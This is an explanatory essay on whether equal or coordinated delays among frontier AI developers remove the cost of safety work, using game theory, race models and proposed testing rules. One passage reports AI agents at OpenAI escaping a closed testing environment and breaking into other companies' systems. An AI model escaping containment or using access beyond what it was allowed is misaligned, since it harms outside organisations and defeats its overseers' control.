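# Equal and coordinated delays among AI rivals: does safety still cost time when everyone waits?

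## What does it mean for AI rivals to delay equally?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two leading AI companies, said that they would rather see their technology advance more slowly, and that slowing it would take an understanding with their rivals. Both companies work at or near the frontier, the most advanced AI capability that any developer has reached. Making frontier systems safe takes time, and a competitor may overtake a developer that spends this time alone. In an equal delay, every rival waits for the same length of time, so nobody appears to fall behind by being careful.

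Hassabis made his plainest statement on a panel without Amodei. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports a broader condition, that every company and every country join in.

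In their joint session on January 20, the two men then differed over how soon artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks) would arrive. Hassabis gave it an even chance by the end of the decade. Amodei thought it might take only one or two years, but said he preferred the slower forecast and asked why the industry could not slow down to match it. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. Speech-recognition software produced the Forum's transcript, but Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) has the same words. Amodei's concern was competition between countries. He said that if the United States stopped selling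 advanced chips to China, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

When Minton Beddoes suggested in the session that everyone should perhaps hope for a later arrival, either Hassabis or Amodei replied that he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world. The World Economic Forum transcript attributes the reply to Hassabis, while Transformer attributes it to Amodei. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models rival firms developing a dangerous technology, also attributes it to Amodei and presents it as his agreement with Hassabis about a pause. The transcript supports a weaker claim, since both men spoke of a slower pace in that session and neither spoke of stopping.

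### Why safety work takes time

Testing is the simplest case. Before a release, the developer or an outside body tests the new model for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in widely used software, and looks for ways around its safeguards. The final round of tests cannot begin until the model is finished. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that Hassabis has since proposed that developers share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch.

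Alignment work, which aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, has no fixed length. Researchers may find a fault months before they find its cause, and if fixing it means changing the training, they have to retrain the model and repeat the tests. Security also takes time, because developers have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model itself. Guarding them against a capable thief can mean new hardware, tighter limits on which employees can access them, and working habits that slow research every day.

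Safety work causes delay only if something else has to wait for it. Engineers can strengthen the defences of one data centre while a training run continues in another. A model that spends 30 days with outside testers may reach customers 30 days later, but if its developer uses those days to train the successor, development hardly slows. Nobody knows how much time safety work needs in total. Hassabis said in Davos that the technical problem was "very tractable" given enough time and space, but that is only an informed expectation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, refers to an "option to buy time" to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but gives no number of months for any of them.

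Safety can also reduce performance. A developer might release its model on schedule, but with a safeguard that makes it refuse a whole class of requests, or a monitor that makes it slower and more expensive to run. Customers then get a weaker product, whereas a delay would only have made them wait. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that companies hesitate to limit their models in this way for fear of losing ground to competitors. A safeguard that sets a model back to what its developer could do two months earlier is roughly equivalent, on the day of release, to a delay of about two months. But the loss of performance lasts as long as the safeguard stays in place, even after a delay would have ended. Months are also easier to compare between companies than the burden of different safeguards on different products, which is one reason proposals for equal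 treatment so often concern time.

### Unilateral, equal and coordinated delay

Suppose two labs are working towards the same capability. Lab A would finish in month 12 and lab B in month 15, so A has a 3-month lead. Proper safety work would pause either lab's development for 4 months.

| | Lab A finishes | Lab B finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | month 12 | month 15 | A first by 3 months |
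| Only A delays by 4 months | month 16 | month 15 | B first by 1 month |
| Only B delays by 4 months | month 12 | month 19 | A first by 7 months |
| Both delay by 4 months | month 16 | month 19 | A first by 3 months |

If A does the work alone, it loses first place. If both labs do it, they finish later but keep the same relative position, meaning their order and the leads between them, so A is still first by 3 months. Because A is ahead, it could also take 2 months for safety by itself and still finish first, in month 14. B has no lead to use, and every month it waits alone adds a month to A's lead. These figures are based on the assumption that each month of delay moves the finishing date by a month and that neither lab copies from the other while it waits.

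A *unilateral delay* is one that a single developer accepts while its rivals carry on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted one in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

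An *equal delay* lasts the same time for every rival, whatever the cause. A chip shortage that held up both labs for 4 months would cause an equal delay, even if no one had agreed to it. A *coordinated delay* is one that rivals accept on condition that the others accept one too, or one that a common rule imposes on them. Under Hassabis's proposal, for example, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if the standards body found major risks in a new model.

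Coordinated delays are not necessarily equal. If a government required both labs to pass the same test, and A passed after 1 month while B needed 5, A's lead would grow from 3 months to 7. Or B, being behind, might agree to a mutual delay only if A waited longer. The last row of the table therefore assumes both that the two labs wait and that they wait equally long.

### Two games

Whether both labs *will* wait is a question for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two small games show where a mutual delay can fail. In each game, a lab either waits, accepting the 4 months of safety work, or races, developing at full speed. The tables list A's ranking of each outcome and then B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). To keep the tables small, both games treat the labs as alike and ignore A's head start. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player,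 in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by informing on the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each lab most prefers to race while the other waits. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives them 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. A promise to wait does not help by itself, because even a lab certain that its rival would keep the promise would gain by defection, that is, by developing faster than the mutual delay allows while the other keeps to it.

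The assurance game differs only in that each lab's first choice is for both to wait, perhaps because a system either lab built in haste could ruin both.

| Assurance game | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better to wait if B waits (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both race, and the labs can remain stuck in the worse one even though neither wants to cheat the other.

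Axios and Transformer both describe the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies they describe, which would like everyone to slow down and won't do it alone, could equally be in an assurance game. The two games differ only in what a lab would do if it were sure its rivals were waiting. Hassabis's answer to Chang leans towards assurance, since she had told him to assume the others were willing. But remarks on a stage can't settle which game the companies are in. A player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers everyone waiting (3) to everyone racing (2), so it could sincerely advocate a joint pause and then break it once it had begun.

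In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, a developer has about an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a disaster. They also discount later gains, counting them as worth less than the same gains today. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, a profit that comes in month 16 instead of month 12 loses about 4 percent of its value. The same two labs could therefore move from the first table to the second if the danger outgrew the profit as their systems advanced.

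Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, would reject both tables. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) reports his view that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself. If he is right, each company gains by waiting whatever its rival does, and no agreement is necessary. OpenAI's pause lends him some support, although it came only after the break-in. *Pacing the Frontier*, however, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Its signatories include Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's own AI division.

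Which game the labs are playing matters because the two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to be "enforceable", to use Amodei's word. Suppose we treat the payoffs as amounts rather than rankings, and a lab loses 2 points if it races while the other waits. Its payoff for racing then falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets when both wait, so mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium.

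In the assurance game, the labs will wait without a penalty for racing if each is confident enough that the other will wait. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. A's average payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, if it waits, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races, so waiting is better only if *p* is above one half. If waiting alone were worth −2 to A instead of 1, A would have to be more than 80 percent sure that B would wait before it waited too. Two labs that both wanted to wait would then race if each put the chance of the other waiting at 70 percent.

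## Does the cost of delay vanish when every rival delays equally?

Both games took the labs' rankings as given. How much a lab loses by waiting depends on what it gains from finishing, especially on whether it cares about when it finishes or only about who is ahead.

Write *Tᵢ* for the month in which developer *i* would finish without any delay, and *dᵢ* for the delay it accepts. It then finishes in month *Tᵢ* + *dᵢ*, and its lead over a rival *j* is

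(*Tⱼ* + *dⱼ*) − (*Tᵢ* + *dᵢ*).

If every developer accepts the same delay *d*, the lead becomes (*Tⱼ* + *d*) − (*Tᵢ* + *d*). The two *d*s cancel and leave *Tⱼ* − *Tᵢ*, the lead before anyone waited. This is true of every pair of rivals. A developer whose payoff depends only on its leads therefore gets the same payoff as it would without the delay. That would be true whether the delay lasted 4 months or 40 years, which suggests that few real payoffs depend only on leads.

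Suppose then that the date matters too. Let *u*(*L*, *t*) be what a developer gets if it finishes in month *t* with a lead of *L* months (a negative lead means that it comes second). If it alone delays by *d* months, it finishes in month *t* + *d* with a lead of *L* − *d*. We can split its loss in two by way of a middle case, in which everybody delays and the lead stays at *L*:

| Part of the loss | Formula | What changes |
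|---|---|---|
| Absolute cost | *u*(*L*, *t*) − *u*(*L*, *t* + *d*) | the date, with the same lead |
| Positional cost | *u*(*L*, *t* + *d*) − *u*(*L* − *d*, *t* + *d*) | the lead, with the same date |

The *positional cost* of delay comes from losing ground to rivals, while the *absolute cost* remains even if no rival gains ground. Together they are the full cost of delaying alone, not counting the delay's effect on safety. Lab A bears both if it waits 4 months while B continues. Equal delay eliminates the positional cost but does not reduce the absolute cost. This requires *d* to be the same for every lab, which a rule that is equal on paper may not achieve.

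### A race without a calendar

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, contains only the positional part. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because only the winner's system can do damage.

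Safety here represents delay. If two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 both choose a safety level of 0.5, they score 0.3 and 0.1. If both choose 1, they score −0.2 and −0.4. The stronger team wins by 0.2 either way, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. If only the stronger team chooses 1, it loses by 0.3, and the chance of disaster is still 50 percent.

The payoffs in this model don't depend on when AI is built. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When both teams move from half safety to full safety, the stronger team's expected payoff doubles from 0.5 to 1. The weaker team's expected payoff also doubles, unless *e* is 1, in which case it stays at 0. Neither team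 is worse off when both increase safety equally.

The teams nevertheless skimp on safety when each chooses for itself. Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, but all know that each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *µ*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains the difference, *se*, whenever the cut turns a defeat into a victory. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which each of *n* teams does with probability 1/*n*. The expected gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the expected loss, *ε*/*n*, when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the teams settle at that safety level, or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, each chooses a safety level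 of 0.5.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's capability lead over the second team, ∆, limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − ∆, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no higher than ∆/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at ∆/*e*. In the example of 0.8 against 0.6, with full enmity, the leader chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If both teams had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, with no risk of disaster.

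The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when each team makes its own best choice:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
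| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk always falls as *µ* rises, because a team can gain little by cutting precautions when capabilities differ widely. Less enmity also lowers the risk, while extra teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that learns it is weak or has a close rival has a reason to take risks.

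If every team took full precautions, every percentage in the table would be zero and the same team would win. Armstrong and colleagues briefly suggest that teams on better terms could consider agreements to move away from the equilibrium when the situation is particularly dangerous. Their model can't show how such an agreement would hold up over time because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, the race is static. Each team chooses once, so no team can watch a rival and respond.

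### What a later date costs

To account for calendar time, suppose that the first of our two labs to finish gets a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. Without safety work, there is a 10 percent chance that the winning system causes a disaster and destroys the prize. Four months of safety work cut this chance to 5 percent. Both labs discount the future at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. The table gives all values as of month 12, when A would finish without a delay.

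| | Winner | Chance of disaster | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | A, month 12 | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| Only A delays | B, month 15 | 10% | 0 | 87.8 |
| Only B delays | A, month 12 | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| Both delay | A, month 16 | 5% | 91.9 | 0 |

With no delay, A has a 90 percent chance of a prize worth 100. If both labs delay, the chance rises to 95 percent, but the prize comes 4 months later. Discounting multiplies its value by about 0.967, so A's expected value is 95 × 0.967, or 91.9. The safety work adds 5 and the absolute cost of delay is 3.1, which leaves a net gain of 1.9. If A delays alone, it loses the race and also bears a positional cost of 91.9, everything it would have had if B had waited. Its safety work then protects nobody, because B's system comes first and still carries the 10 percent risk.

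The gain from equal delay is small, and it disappears at a discount rate of about 16 percent a year, where the later prize is worth only 90 to A despite the better odds. At the original 10 percent, the same safety work would still be worthwhile if it took 6 months but not if it took 7. A could therefore reject a delay out of impatience, even though it would lose no ground to its rivals.

B finishes second whether both labs wait or neither does, so the prize alone leaves it indifferent to a mutual delay. B gains only if A waits and B doesn't, which gives it a strong reason to defect. B might still favour a mutual delay because it fears a disaster for reasons unrelated to the prize.

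A company that already sells AI products, by contrast, keeps earning income while it waits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two such firms, each of which can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Each firm's profit rises by *α* for each unit of its own capability and falls by *β* for each unit of its rival's, where *α* > *β*. If both race, adding one unit of capability per unit of time, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. If one firm pauses alone, its profit shrinks at rate *β*, so it gives up *α* in growth. If both pause, profits stay constant and each firm gives up only *α* − *β*. The positional part of the cost is therefore *β*, and it vanishes when both pause. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, an equal pause costs each firm half as much as a lone pause.

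The more a firm suffers from its rival's progress, therefore, the more of the cost of delay disappears when the rival stops too. If *β* were as large as *α*, profit would depend only on the capability gap, and a joint pause would cost neither firm any profit, as in the race of Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar division in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm's market share depends on the gap between the rivals and the size of the prize depends on the firm's own technology. In one of their illustrations, a firm level with its rival gains 0.8 in profit growth by continuing alone, of which 0.5 comes from taking market share. If both firms stop together, each keeps half the market and gives up only the other 0.3.

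A joint delay can cost both firms more than it is worth to them, even if neither falls behind the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a speed *g*, slower than the firms can race, and there is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the level that safety has reached. If two firms keep to this speed, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) instead of *α* − *β*. They give up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in growth to avoid the hazard. If the hazard rate is the same at every level beyond the safe one, pacing together is better for both firms than racing together only when that rate exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the threshold is 0.5 per unit of time. Below it, both firms would rather race, though neither gains ground on the other by doing so. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as an end to the firms' profits, and note that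 pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the losses to society.

### Who bears the absolute cost

For the developer, the absolute cost includes both delayed income and running costs. A lab that suspends a training run saves some electricity, but it still pays its researchers and the rent on its data centres while its chips age. The models of Fudenberg and Koh leave these costs out. In the prize example, extra expenses of 0.5 a month would wipe out A's gain of 1.9 from a joint delay.

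Most of the benefits of a powerful AI system would probably go to people other than its developer, and a delay would make them wait too. In the meantime, they would suffer harms that the system could have prevented. Suppose that it would prevent 1,000 deaths a month by speeding up the search for new medicines. A 4-month delay then means 4,000 deaths that an earlier system would have prevented, whichever lab builds it. A's 91.9 doesn't include these deaths. People with no stake in which lab wins lose nothing when one lab falls behind another, so keeping the labs' relative position the same doesn't make up for what they lose by waiting.

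Positional losses, by contrast, are mostly gains for rivals. When A delays alone in the prize example, it loses 90 and B gains 87.8. Together the two labs lose only 2.2, because the prize arrives 3 months later. A government that weighed their interests equally would care little about A's loss itself and more that the safer system had lost.

The developer's calculation also understates what safety is worth to everyone else. The prize example values a disaster at zero, the same as missing the prize. If A instead counted a disaster as a loss of 100, racing would be worth 80 to it and a joint delay about 87, and the delay would be worthwhile at discount rates up to about 35 percent instead of 16. So whether an equal delay is worth the lost time depends heavily on whose losses are counted, and on probabilities that nobody has measured.

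### Hockey helmets and large houses

Economists made the general argument for equal restraint long before anyone applied it to AI. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with Teddy Green, a Bruins hockey player who had suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. *Newsweek* had reported why other players still wouldn't wear helmets. Some were vain or afraid of ridicule, but many believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but said he did so because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he had not.

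A column in the Taipei Times (2005) draws the same contrast more sharply, saying that players left to themselves always skate without helmets, yet in secret ballots almost always favour a rule requiring them. Separating the two costs explains how both choices can be sensible. If a helmet makes its wearer slightly slower, a player who wears one alone loses ground to his opponents. That disadvantage disappears when everyone wears one, and each player accepts only some discomfort in exchange for a safer head.

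Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, extended this reasoning to what people buy. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000. He reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is bigger than their neighbours'. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Frank therefore calls housing a positional good, one whose value depends strongly on what others have, and holiday time a nonpositional good, using terms he credits to Fred Hirsch. He argues that people competing for positional goods spend too much on them and too little on everything else, as two rival countries do when each adds weapons to match the other and neither becomes more secure.

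Frank argues that countries would have no arms race if they cared as much about their relative standing in domestic consumption as in weapons, because the penalty of living worse than a rival would offset the advantage of being better armed. AI developers similarly divide their effort between speed and safety. If customers and investors compared labs on safety as closely as on capability, a lab that cut its precautions would fall behind its rivals on safety as it moved ahead on capability. Zuckerberg's view that competition already rewards safety implies that they do. Kashdan and Klein, in a critique of Frank, call it a shaky assumption that leisure is much less positional than the things he would tax. The same doubt applies to any claim that only speed is positional in AI.

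The hockey analogy is weakest when applied to the absolute losses from delay. A season has the same number of games and wins however fast the players skate, so they lose almost nothing if everyone skates slightly slower. Houses are a closer match for AI, since a bigger house is useful even if every neighbour has one too, and Frank doesn't claim that absolute size doesn't matter. Someone who reasons from hockey helmets alone would conclude that equal delay does almost no harm, and would overlook everything that users lose by waiting.

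In another respect, AI developers need a common rule more than hockey players do. A player who wears a helmet alone still protects his own head, but a lab that delays alone may get no protection, because a disaster caused by its rival would strike it too. A single holdout also does more damage in AI, because one lab that refuses to wait may take the whole prize, while one player without a helmet gains a small advantage and leaves the others as well protected as before. Schelling describes this difference in terms of the smallest group that can gain by restraining itself even if nobody else does. Boat owners who share the cost of a lighthouse can benefit even if others use it without paying, but whalers who respect a catch limit may gain nothing, however many they are, if enough others ignore it. In the prize example, the smallest such group is both labs together.

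Schelling's argument also relies on two simplifications that he acknowledges. He treats all the players as identical, and he generally assumes that each can see what the others choose, which he calls "a special case, and often an especially easy one to deal with". A referee can see whether a hockey player is wearing a helmet, but outsiders cannot see whether a lab has stopped training. The labs also differ in what they gain from a delay. The hockey player who said that nobody would mind a helmet rule was speaking for players who would all benefit from it, whereas lab B comes second with or without the delay and so does not have that reason to vote for one.

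Compulsion can also change what people infer from a choice. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet his league requires, though he might seem cowardly if he wore one by choice. Investors might likewise take a lab's lone pause as a sign of technical trouble, but they would learn nothing about any particular lab from a pause required of all. A common rule would then spare developers this suspicion, a harm that is not reflected in the finishing times or the prize.

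A rule that suits every member of a group may still be bad for people outside it. Schelling notes that when a group faces a dilemma of this kind, "organizing a disciplined choice is *their* problem, not necessarily ours", and his examples include conspirators organising a monopoly. Companies that agree to hold back a product are in some ways such a group. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the established firms and their profits. An equal delay does protect each firm's position, and the public benefits from it only if the firms use the time to make their systems safer.

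## Does the same rule delay every rival by the same amount?

A government can impose one rule on every developer and still delay them by different amounts. The rule might require a test of fixed length, slow down the work, or forbid anyone to reach a certain level of capability before a set date. The table shows how an example of each would affect labs A and B, which would otherwise reach the same capability in month 12 and month 15.

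| Rule | Lab A finishes | Lab B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | month 12 | month 15 | 3 months |
| Every lab takes a 3-month test | month 15 | month 18 | 3 months |
| All work takes a quarter longer | month 15 | month 18.75 | 3.75 months |
| Nobody crosses the threshold before month 16 | month 16 | month 16 | none |

Each of these rules delays A by 3 or 4 months, while B's delay ranges from 1 to 3.75 months, and only the fixed test delays both equally.

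The slowdown delays B more because B has more work left to do. A's lead is the same whenever the slowdown begins, as long as A hasn't finished. If it began in month 8, A's remaining 4 months would become 5 and B's remaining 7 would become 8.75, so A would still finish 3.75 months ahead. The wording of the rule matters more. If it had labs work at three quarters of their usual speed, everything would take a third longer instead of a quarter, and A's lead would grow to 4 months.

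A speed limit is different again, because it may slow only the faster lab. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each lab work out how fast it could advance safely and commit to going no faster, unless that would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Suppose A and B start level, and A is ahead only because it makes 5 units of progress a month while B makes 4. A common limit of 4 units a month would slow A to B's pace, and both would finish in month 15. But if both labs make 5 units a month and A merely started earlier, the same limit slows both by a fifth and stretches A's lead from 3 months to 3.75. The effect of a speed limit on a lead therefore depends on whether the lead came from a faster pace or an earlier start.

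The ban in the last row matches what AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls pacing, which means controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AIs above a specified capability level. The ban erases A's lead only because it ends after month 15, when B would have reached the threshold anyway. If it ended in month 14, A would cross then and B a month later. Even if the ban erases the lead, A might pull ahead again as soon as it ends, because A reaches the threshold in month 12 and has 4 months there to try out ideas on small models, while B has only 1.

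### A shared testing requirement

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

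Suppose A needs 6 months to develop each new generation of its model, every test takes 3 months, and A starts on the successor during the test if the rule allows it. The next table shows the month each generation reaches customers.

| Generation | No test | Test holds up release only | Test also holds up internal use and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | month 12 | month 15 | month 15 |
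| Second | month 18 | month 21 | month 24 |
| Third | month 24 | month 27 | month 33 |

Under the release-only test, every generation arrives 3 months late. If A also has to leave the model idle until it passes, each generation adds another 3 months, so the third arrives 9 months late. Under either version, B loses as much time as A if it needs as many generations, so A keeps its lead. But the two versions differ greatly in the total delay and in how much time researchers have to make the successor safer.

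The release-only version can also help the leader. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, and rivals can buy access to a model once it is on sale. During the 3 months that A's model is with the testers, A's researchers can use it, while B and other customers have to wait.

Amodei (2026) has since asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, which names five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that the testers' findings could block internal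 training as well as releases, and that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A test that can block training could therefore produce the accumulating delays in the last column.

Anthropic had shown congressional offices a weaker proposal a few weeks earlier. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model under the draft bill. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that the court could do so only over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's head of federal affairs told critics that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. A procedure that may end in court has no fixed length, so two labs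 with equally risky models could face very different delays.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the major labs already test their models before release and use outside testers. A legal requirement would therefore delay a lab only to the extent that it demanded more than the lab already does. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that companies such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. If he is right, the same requirement would delay a lab that uses the tests to look for problems longer than it would delay a lab that tries to get through them as quickly as possible.

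Even identical tests cause unequal delays if there are too few testers, because some labs have to queue. Suppose a single agency can run one 3-month test at a time, and A submits its model in month 12. If B submits in month 15, the agency has just finished testing A's model, so A's lead stays at 3 months. But if B submits in month 13, its test can't begin until month 15, and it gets its result in month 18. A got its result in month 15, so its lead has grown from 1 month to 3. A third lab that submitted in month 14 would get its result in month 21, 6 months after A, although it finished building its model only 2 months after A did.

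With only one tester, any two labs will finish testing at least 3 months apart, however close together they submit their models. This makes the first place in the queue valuable, so a lab might submit a model before it is ready.

The queue also lengthens if developers speed up and testers do not. Four labs that each finish a model every 4 months submit 12 models a year, but one agency can test only 4. After a year, 8 models are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 2 years for its test to start. The agency would need three teams working in parallel to keep up. Amodei describes the same problem in medicine, where drug candidates typically take 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulators. He expects AI to produce so many candidates that, without reform, they will overload the system. He doesn't apply this to the testing of AI, but if models help their developers build successors faster,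 the agency that tests them will have the same problem.

A test takes money as well as time, and paying for it can delay a small firm further. Suppose that each test costs the developer $50 million in staff, computing and fees. A firm that spends $10 billion a year on research spends that much in less than 2 days, while a firm that spends $500 million a year takes more than 5 weeks. If both firms have to take the money from their research budgets, the test delays the smaller one by about 3 months and 5 weeks and the larger one by about 3 months and 2 days.

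Tech Trenches makes this complaint about testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period together, saying that a lab still trying to reach the frontier would carry the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. Anthropic's own framework would exempt the smallest firms. Anthropic (2026) recommends that the obligations apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The firm in the example would probably be exempt. A firm that spent just over $1 billion would not be, and the $50 million would delay it by about 18 days.

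### A wait between generations

The most unusual of Amodei's five principles concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models, which in turn build even better ones. He wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful account of his essay, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that he compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Amodei presents the limit as an alternative to stopping AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

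Suppose first that all work on the successor stops during a 2-month wait. A lab that normally needs 4 months per generation then needs 6, and one that normally needs 6 needs 8. The table shows how many generations each would complete in a year.

| Wait after each generation | Lab on a 4-month cycle | Lab on a 6-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 months | 2 | 1.5 |
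| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A 2-month wait per generation cuts the faster lab's yearly output by a third and the slower lab's by a quarter. Over two years, the faster lab would complete 4 generations instead of 6, and the slower lab would complete 3 instead of 4.

Whether a required wait between generations shortens the faster lab's lead in months depends on how many generations each lab needs. Suppose the wait is 2 months, and lab A reaches the target capability through three generations of 4 months each, while lab B takes three generations of 5 months each. Both labs wait twice, so A finishes in month 16 and B in month 19, the same 3-month gap as without the waits. If B instead gets there in two larger steps of 7.5 months each, it waits only once and finishes in month 17, which cuts A's lead to 1 month. A rule that counts generations therefore gives labs a reason to build fewer models with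 bigger jumps between them, even though its purpose is to let people study each new model before it helps build another.

**What continues during the wait.** In practice the work would slow down rather than stop, since the wait keeps one model out of one kind of research. The lab's researchers can carry on without it, and they still have the previous model to help them. Suppose that the new model makes research *s* times as fast as its predecessor did. In a wait of *w* months, the lab does *w* months of work at the old speed, which the new model would have helped it finish in *w*/*s* months. It therefore loses

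*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*).

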